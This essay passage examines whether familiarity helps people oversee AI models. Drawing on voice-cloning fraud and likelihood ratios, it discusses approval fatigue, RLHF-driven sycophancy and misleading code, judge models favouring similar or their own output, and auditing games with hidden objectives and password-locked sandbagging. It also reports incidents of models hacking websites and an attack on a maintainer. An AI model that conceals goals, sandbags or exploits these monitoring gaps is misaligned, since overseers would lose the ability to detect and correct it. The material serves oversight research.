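Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. We would expect this drop if a long run of harmless requests made testers complacent. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the refusal rate may have dropped because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't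 tell whether testers became worse at distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones or more inclined to approve any command.

The experiment is strong evidence that people often approve dangerous commands in a routine series of requests, but weaker evidence about experienced overseers. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something went wrong, much like the online workers in the studies of automation bias. The decline happened within a single session, so it may be due to ordinary tiredness rather than months of experience with a model. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was arguing for its own product.

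Real sessions show a similar pattern. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These groups are harder to compare because users had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work in each.

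### Training on human approval

The habits of the people who judge a model can also affect the model. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores new answers. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If people regularly approve a certain kind of mistake, RLHF can make it more common.

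Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics for one such mistake, which is agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealised form of the training, the probability of an answer y changes from P(y) to:

P′(y) = P(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

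Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and answers that agree always score one point higher than answers that correct the user. The odds of agreement are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. With β at 1, training multiplies these odds by e, about 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 76% of the time. If corrections get the extra point instead, the same training makes agreement rarer.

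Shapira and colleagues then looked at which case applies to publicly available reward models. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually correct. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. For those questions, the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user. On the other questions, the same procedure made agreement less frequent.

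The answers people like can differ from the ones they expect, but the two overlap when a rater prefers an answer because it matches what she already believes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that this would happen most when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as users did with the thumbs-up ratings behind OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

#### An early experiment and a challenge to it

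In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about a long story and argue for the answers, and to write short programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often these evaluators accepted wrong output.

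| Task | Wrong output accepted before RLHF | Wrong output accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but their wrong programs changed in ways that made the evaluators' usual checks less likely to catch them. Evaluators usually tried a program on a few simple inputs, and after training, wrong programs could pass all of these tests. Evaluators also tended to look first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of them. Its programs were also harder to read, which encouraged evaluators to rely on their tests.

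Those results would worry anyone who thinks knowing a model's usual errors is enough, but later work has cast doubt on how far they apply to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

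Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on story questions with the general reward model, but they gave both models the full story, replaced the original language model with a newer one and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gain reward without becoming more accurate. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model's information was limited by design, because people in earlier experiments hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those people had other aids.

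Chandna and colleagues challenge only part of the original work. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut short about a third of that model's prompts. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' experiment therefore remains evidence that people accept more errors when training has rewarded a model for seeming right and given it little chance to be right, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has that result.

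### AI models as overseers

People now leave much of the reviewing to other AI models, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A reviewing model usually hasn't had the repeated contact with the other model that makes people familiar with each other, but the two models may be similar. If the work is close to what the reviewing model would have produced, it will contain little that the reviewing model treats as unexpected.

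Several research teams have found that language models tend to favour their own output (summarised in *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). One explanation, from Wataoka and colleagues (2024), is that models give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text they would have predicted. A model's own writing is predictable to it almost by definition. Favouring predictable text is the closest parallel in AI to judging something by whether it matches expectations. But models' preference for their own output is not always a mistake, since a strong model may prefer its answers because they are better.

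#### Judges that resemble the models they judge

Choosing a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far pairs of models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers adjusted for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

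In the simplest version, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their chance agreement is 82%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The measure that Goel and colleagues used also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

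They then had nine models mark other models' written answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. The Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. When the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy, marks still correlated with similarity, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

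A judge may approve a similar model's wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. In that case the judge isn't being less watchful, and telling it to check more carefully wouldn't help. Human overseers can also share a model's false beliefs, but that is a different weakness from complacency. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove similarity caused the higher marks.

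A comparison of 130 models, published in February 2025, found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. It predates today's leading models, so it doesn't show how similar they are. If the trend has continued, a second opinion from another company's model is less useful than it appears.

#### Models that review their own actions

Khullar and colleagues tested a more specific bias. They asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of an action, such as a change to some code. In one version, the model saw the action in a new conversation. In another, the model had just produced the action, and they asked for the rating as a follow-up. The action was the same, so any difference in the ratings came from how the model encountered it.

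Models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it was part of their own earlier output. In the main coding test, when a model rated code in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working change got a better rating than a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its code in a follow-up, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. In another test, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve code in which it had followed a malicious instruction planted in the files.

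The bias depended on the code appearing as the model's own contribution to the conversation. It largely disappeared when a model rated its own code in a new conversation, where the code was just as predictable to it, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the bias. Merely telling a model that it had written the code also made little difference to its rating. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to the way people defend a course of action because they have already committed to it.

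Developers can easily avoid most of this bias by moving the action to a new conversation before asking for a rating. They may not realise they need to, because they often test a monitor on examples that other models wrote, and the follow-up format worked well on those in the coding test. A programmer has no equivalent, because even if she takes a break or asks a colleague, she can't review today's code as if she had never seen the model's work.

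### The case for experienced overseers

Many programmers would object that they supervise a model better after six months than in the first week. They know, for example, that it calls functions that don't exist or writes tests that can't fail, and they look for those errors first. A newcomer has to read everything with equal suspicion and will probably miss more. Experienced programmers also know which tasks the model handles well, so they can save their effort for the others.

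Some evidence suggests that experienced overseers can stay watchful. Users rejected plans far more often than single commands, experts on realistic tasks showed little automation bias, and experienced testers sensed something wrong with GPT-4o when the automated tests did not. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

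A programmer also has resources that a grandmother on the phone lacks. She can give the model the same task again to see whether it does the same thing, run the code, read the record of every change, and compare this week's work with last month's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations from an AI system reduce over-reliance when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Software often meets that condition. Nobody is crying on the phone or telling her to keep the matter secret, and she can usually wait until morning to decide.

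These advantages don't all help against a model that isn't what she takes it for. Knowing the usual errors helps when a weaker substitute or a fault produces more of them, or produces strange new ones. It helps less if training has removed the errors she looks for and left others, as it did with the programs in the 2024 experiment. It may not help at all against a model that works well on her tasks and behaves badly elsewhere.

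Records and reruns help a programmer only if she uses them, and she has little reason to when nothing seems odd. She could rerun a sample of tasks every week whether or not she was suspicious, but then the routine would protect her, not her familiarity with the model. Her records would still be more useful than her memory after a problem came to light, because she could go back to them.

The absence of fear is the least important difference. Anthropic's testers were under no threat and still approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

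### What carries over from voices and faces

People probably take a model's identity for granted, as they do a speaker's. In the experiment with the changing interviewer, most people didn't notice when a similar voice replaced the first unless the researchers had warned them. A programmer fixing a bug is thinking about the bug, and may go weeks without wondering which model wrote the code. She too might notice a change of model more often if she knew what to look for.

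Overseers may also explain away a familiar model's odd answers, as people do with the oddities of someone they know, because a model's answers vary from one request to the next. But no experiment reported here has tested whether long-standing users excuse more oddities in a model than new users do.

The results for celebrity faces apply only loosely to AI oversight. People who knew a face well were more likely to call a picture real, and people who had used Claude Code a lot were more likely to let it act without asking. But the first group judged each picture, while the second chose a setting that meant they didn't have to judge each action. Reading code has no clear equivalent to detailed memory of how one person sounds, and little or no equivalent to affection for a relative, fear of losing them or a caller's demand for secrecy.

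People who often texted a friend were better at telling that friend from an AI imitation. This result favours overseers, because programmers also communicate with models almost entirely in writing.

The third premise is therefore only partly right. Experienced users let more of a model's actions through without looking at them first, and people who face a long series of requests approve most of the dangerous ones. But someone who clicks "approve" out of habit may not be judging the output at all, while the premise is about people who judge it by whether it matches what they know of the model.

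Researchers could test this directly by planting the same errors in users' own projects, comparing users who have had ten sessions with the model with those who have had 750. The errors should be easy to undo, and some should be typical of the model while others are quite unlike it. If experienced users caught more of the typical errors but fewer of the others, their knowledge of the model would be helping them oversee it but making them worse at overseeing a substitute.

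## Evidence that separates a genuine source from a good imitation

A grandmother may be right that a caller sounds like Daniel and still not know how much that should count, because it depends on how often an impostor would sound like him too. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over the other. It is the probability of the evidence if the source is genuine, divided by its probability if the source is an imitation. A ratio above 1 favours a genuine source, and a ratio below 1 favours an imitation. Evidence with a ratio of 1 shouldn't change anyone's mind.

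### A match against a stranger and against a clone

Strangers in the study by Barrington and colleagues typically answered "same person" for 100% of real pairs, 11% of pairs of similar voices and 83% of pairs that included a clone. If we treat these medians as probabilities, "it sounds like her" has two very different ratios:

against a similar-sounding stranger: 1.00 / 0.11 ≈ 9

against a clone: 1.00 / 0.83 ≈ 1.2

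Multiplying the ratio by the odds before hearing the voice gives the odds after hearing it. Suppose a mother thinks, from the story alone, that the caller is equally likely to be her daughter or an impostor. If every impostor had to use their own voice, a match would raise the odds that the caller is her daughter to 9 to 1, or 90%. If every impostor had a clone of the daughter's voice, a match would raise the odds only to 1.2 to 1, or about 55%.

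The mother doesn't know whether an impostor would use a voice clone. If one impostor in ten used a clone, impostors would sound right about 18% of the time, and her daughter would be 5.5 times as likely as an impostor to sound right. If half of them used clones, her daughter would be only 2.1 times as likely. A matching voice therefore becomes weaker evidence as cloning spreads, even though the mother's hearing and her daughter's voice haven't changed.

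These numbers are rough because they come from medians and from listeners who compared two clips of people they didn't know. Software also picked the most similar voice available for each speaker, so an ordinary stranger's voice would fool fewer people and give a higher ratio. A mother might do better than 1.2 against a clone of her daughter's voice. If she accepted 95% of her daughter's real calls but only 35% of clones, her ratio would be 2.7, which is useful but far from proof.

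Hearing the voice again may not help either. When Barrington and colleagues paired two clips from the same clone, the median listener said "same person" every time. A scammer who calls back the next day with the same clone will sound like the same person, but that is no evidence that either call came from the daughter.

### Why a voice is not a fingerprint

Forensic scientists face the same problem when a court wants to know who is speaking on a recording. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews eight decades of attempts to solve it. In 1962, Lawrence Kersta of Bell Laboratories popularised the "voiceprint", a method of comparing spectrograms (pictures of the sound energy in speech) by eye. He reported 99.65% correct identifications. Examiners did worse in a later study of 34,996 comparisons. In conditions meant to resemble casework, those who had to reach a decision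 made false identifications about 6% of the time and false eliminations about 13%.

Yang and colleagues argue that a voice has no fixed imprint. A person's voice varies from day to day and changes over the years. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels, for example, shifted between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Different people's voices also overlap, so recordings of two people can be very similar.

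They recommend that examiners compare two explanations, that the known speaker made the recording or that someone else from a relevant population did, and report a likelihood ratio. The ratio depends on both how similar the recordings are and how common their shared features are. A regional accent that thousands of men share is weak evidence that a caller is Daniel, while an unusual lisp is much stronger evidence.

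Rare features lose this advantage against a clone, because a good clone copies the lisp along with the accent. Automatic systems have a similar limitation. Yang and colleagues cite one with an equal error rate of 0.39% on a standard benchmark, so it can be set to reject 0.39% of genuine speakers and accept 0.39% of other people. Under the benchmark's conditions, a match would be about 255 times as likely from the genuine speaker as from another person. But the benchmark uses recordings of real speakers, so the figure doesn't apply to clones.

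Examiners must also consider the possibility that software reproduced the speaker's characteristics. Yang and colleagues describe recent work that compares a particular person's real speech with clones of their voice, one speech sound at a time, to find differences. This could help an investigator who has good recordings and time to analyse them, but not someone answering a phone call.

### Calling back and code words

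Families can avoid the problem by relying on something other than the voice. Caller ID is a poor choice because it is trivial to fake, as *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025) notes. Calling back is much better. If the grandmother hangs up and dials the number she has always used for Daniel, she will normally reach his phone, and a copy of his voice won't help a scammer answer it. If Daniel picks up at work and knows nothing about an accident, she will know the first call was fake.

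An unanswered call is harder to interpret. Suppose Daniel would miss 95% of calls if he were in a cell and 40% on an ordinary working day. No answer would then favour the caller's story by a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. A scammer can explain the lack of an answer in advance by saying that the police have taken Daniel's phone. The grandmother should then try his parents, a flatmate or someone else who can find out where he is.

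Calling a second person also helps if a scammer has stolen Daniel's phone or persuaded his phone company to move his number to another handset, because the scammer might then answer the return call.

The greater difficulty may be ending the first call. Arshad reports that a man kept Deborah Del Mastro from calling her daughter for five hours. He began by asking whether anyone was with her, ordering her not to speak and telling her to leave the house at once.

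A family code word can be checked during the call. Suppose that a frightened Daniel would remember it 80% of the time, and that a scammer would guess it once in 1,000 attempts. Daniel would then be 800 times as likely as a scammer to give the right word, but a scammer would be only about five times as likely as Daniel to fail. A grandmother who was 99% sure she was talking to Daniel would still be about 95% sure after the caller failed to give the word, so she might easily excuse him. A firm rule, such as never sending money without either the word or a return call, would spare her from judging whether the caller was Daniel.

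Code words can also leak. A pet's name may be on social media, and a thief who can read the family's messages may find the word there. The grandmother might give it away by prompting the caller, or a scammer might ask her for it "to make sure it's really you" and use it on the next call.

Participants in the staged cloned-voice calls in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no immediate defence except code words that scammers would find hard to work out. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion, gave Arshad similar advice. These opinions are sensible, but they don't show whether frightened people would remember to ask for the word. Good figures on how many families have a code word, or call back before paying, are hard to find. In the best-known cases, the deception ended when the victim reached the real relative, which is some evidence that contacting the relative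 works and that people often try it late.

### What a long record can prove

An overseer usually has far more evidence about a model than a grandmother has about one phone call. A programmer may have seen a thousand sessions without any sign of bad intent. The likelihood ratio for the whole record compares how probable it would be if the model were trustworthy with how probable it would be if the model were not. If the sessions are independent, this is the product of the ratios for each session:

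total ratio = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If an untrustworthy model would have behaved identically in every session, each session's likelihood ratio is 1, and so is their product, however many sessions there are. If an untrustworthy model would visibly misbehave in about 1% of sessions, each session without visible misbehaviour has a ratio of about 1.01 in favour of trustworthiness, and a thousand of them multiply to about 21,000. Two people who agree on everything the model has done can therefore disagree completely about how reassuring its record is, because they expect different behaviour from an untrustworthy model.

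They may disagree about whether the sessions are independent. The finance worker in Hong Kong who paid the deepfake fraudsters at first suspected phishing, according to Arshad. He put his doubts aside because the other people on the video call looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised, but all of them were fakes. Suppose there were four of them and he gave each a ratio of 9, as if strangers were trying to pass for his colleagues. Multiplying the ratios would give about 6,600. But fraudsters who could fake one colleague could probably fake the others, so each extra face added very little evidence.

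A thousand sessions of fixing bugs in the same project have a similar weakness. If the model has no reason to misbehave in one session, it probably has no reason to in the rest. In the extreme case, the thousand sessions together provide little more evidence than one, with a ratio of 1.01.

The record must also cover the situations that matter. Suppose that 90% of the untrustworthy models a developer might accidentally create would misbehave visibly in 1% of sessions, and the other 10% would behave well until they met a situation the overseer has never seen. A thousand clean sessions would almost rule out the first kind, but not the second. The total likelihood ratio would be about 10, and another million clean sessions would barely raise it. That could still be valuable, since it would raise someone's confidence in the model from 99% to 99.9%, but it would be less reassuring if the remaining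 0.1% included the worst outcomes.

Finally, overseers have to notice misbehaviour. If they noticed only a tenth of it in the first example, the ratio for each clean session would fall from 1.01 to about 1.001. A thousand clean sessions would then give a ratio of 2.7 instead of 21,000. If an overseer has become less watchful, the record may look clean partly because she missed problems.

### Track records in developers' risk reports

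Anthropic made this argument about its own models in a February 2026 risk report. It considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 had coherent misaligned goals, meaning harmful aims that the model would pursue consistently across many situations. Anthropic argued that people had used earlier models so widely, including for fairly high-stakes work, that such goals would probably have produced warning signs. Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities, so Anthropic thought it very unlikely to have such goals either.

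Anthropic doesn't claim that this reasoning will work for every future model. The reasoning depends on having a similar predecessor that was not dramatically less capable, and on researchers having looked hard for problems. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might do nothing noticeable for months to avoid getting caught, in which case a clean record "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment". It considers this very unlikely because it would expect to have seen less successful attempts at the same strategy first. In terms of the example above, Anthropic believes that well below 10% of untrustworthy models would wait.

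Anthropic supports this view with other evidence, including tests in simulated scenarios and an argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide such goals from the company. It admits that its case is weaker for misalignment that appears only in a narrow set of situations, which is the type most relevant to concealment and to Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer a few months later.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the same argument in a separate Anthropic report on sabotage. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that the two models may differ too much for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR called this a minor issue. It had more serious doubts about whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals, partly because it expected the model to recognise that test scenarios were artificial.

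METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. So METR also relies on a track record, in this case that of the model under review. Public use covers many situations that a developer wouldn't think to test, but a few uneventful weeks are weak evidence against a model that would wait longer before misbehaving.

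METR was more critical when Anthropic relied on the impressions of people who knew the model, in the part of the February report that assessed whether AI could automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 and its predecessors were too capable for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that the survey was little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the wording and detail of the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The survey covered the model's capabilities, not its goals, but METR's response shows that an outside reviewer may give little weight to the judgement of experienced users.

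Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives less weight than before to the argument from similarity between models when assessing Claude Mythos Preview, because its capability gain over Opus 4.6 was larger than those in previous releases. In August, the company raised its overall estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

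The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed that August report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He thinks Anthropic is probably right that the expected harm from unknown, situation-specific misalignment is low, but finds its reasons weak, mostly amounting to "our experience suggests this". He also questions whether the company would notice a problem. In three incidents during Anthropic's evaluations, AI models with unintended internet access had hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after events at OpenAI. The trust that can request an outside review of the report had not done so.

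The August report covered events up to 15 July, 13 days before the UK AI Security Institute noticed the first signs of Mythos 5's attack. A few runs in an unfamiliar situation, like those in the attack, can outweigh a very large number of observations from familiar situations.

### Checks on a model's identity

An overseer can also use checks that don't rely on recognition. The table shows how well each works against the three ways a model may not be what she thinks it is.

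| Check | Substitution | Alteration | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified weights | Strong, if she can check what the provider is running | Strong for later changes to the weights | None |
| Provenance records | Some help | Good, if the records are complete and honest | May reveal a cause |
| Stored reference outputs | Good, with enough samples | Good, if the saved prompts bring out the change | None |
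| Blind comparison of outputs | Good, if people can perceive the difference | Good, on the same condition | None |
| Examination of internals | Possible, but usually unnecessary | Some help | Some help, but unreliable |

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. To let others verify a copy, a developer runs the weights file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code, and publishes the code. Changing a single weight changes the code, and with a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same code. Matching codes are therefore overwhelming evidence that two files are identical.

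Someone who downloads a model can calculate the code herself, but a customer who uses a model through an API has to trust the provider or special hardware that reports what it has loaded. The check also covers only the weights. Claude's three faults in 2025 were in the systems that ran the models, so the code could have matched the whole time. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update, a new code would have shown that the model had changed, but not that it had become worse.

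Provenance records list where a model came from, including its training data, its earlier versions and who changed it. They could reveal tampering from before anyone calculated a code. But they are only as reliable as the information entered in them, and Anthropic says it can't definitively rule out poisoned data or other sabotage in its own training.

Stored reference outputs can be used in statistical tests for substitution. They also give an overseer something more reliable than memory to compare new answers with, much as the labelled photographs did in the experiments by Kramer and colleagues. But they can't show whether the model was already compromised when she saved them.

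In a blind comparison, a colleague shows a programmer who suspects that a model has changed pairs of answers, one old and one new, without saying which is which, so that her expectations don't bias her judgment. If she identifies the new answer in all ten pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation, since guessing would succeed only once in 1,024 attempts. If she does no better than chance, her feeling that the model has changed may have come from a few bad days.

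None of these comparisons helps detect concealment, because the model hasn't changed. An auditor has to elicit the behaviour the model would show elsewhere, ideally with a test the model doesn't detect, or look for signs of concealment in its internals.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviour

Researchers test such methods with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues. The model's hidden objective involved reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores answers. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this objective, but three of the four teams found it. Anthropic's February risk report adds that the model readily confessed until it was given intensive extra training not to. A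 model that was better at concealing its objective might have been harder to catch.

A later game had much less encouraging results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide what they can do. A red team built five models. Two were sandbaggers, which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers, and could compare all five with a weaker model they knew to be harmless.

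| Stage | Time allowed | Methods | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 person-hours | Reading outputs, trying different prompts, and using probes on the models' internal activity | 1 of 5 |
| Second | 80 person-hours | Further training on correct answers | 2 of 5 |

In the first stage, the blue team identified one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. Five models are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the verdicts were clearly not good evidence of sandbagging.

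The sandbaggers were hardest to detect when the red team had trained them to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, including the probabilities it assigned to words. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to a voice clone. Auditors who looked only at the outputs saw a convincing imitation of the weaker model. Probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms over odd behavior in the harmless models.

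Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full abilities of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. A developer who only wants to measure a model's real abilities may not need to know whether it was. Taylor and colleagues caution that their password-locked models may be easier to fix with training than a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

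Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely admitted to. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
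|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many plain-text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with their first words already chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Ordinary chat reliably revealed habits such as flattery, which appeared in everyday answers. It rarely exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An outside user could talk to that model for years without seeing anything wrong. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to ask next. This method exposed the model in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of two versions.

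Looking inside the models helped in some cases. Among the easier models, the investigator identified a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. But tools that examined or changed internal activity did worse overall than the best ways of prompting, and on the hardest models they lowered the investigator's average success rate. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might make better use of these tools.

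A clean audit is more reassuring when the auditor had a better chance of finding any problem. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. If an auditor with those success rates never raised a false alarm, a clean result would have a ratio of 1 / (1 − 0.513), or about 2.1, for the easiest group and about 1.3 for the hardest. The ratio for the hardest group is little better than that of a voice match against a clone. The best tool found 86.6% of hidden behaviours in the easiest group, for a ratio of about 7.5. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their groups future leading models will most resemble, so a developer can't tell which of these ratios applies to its own audit.
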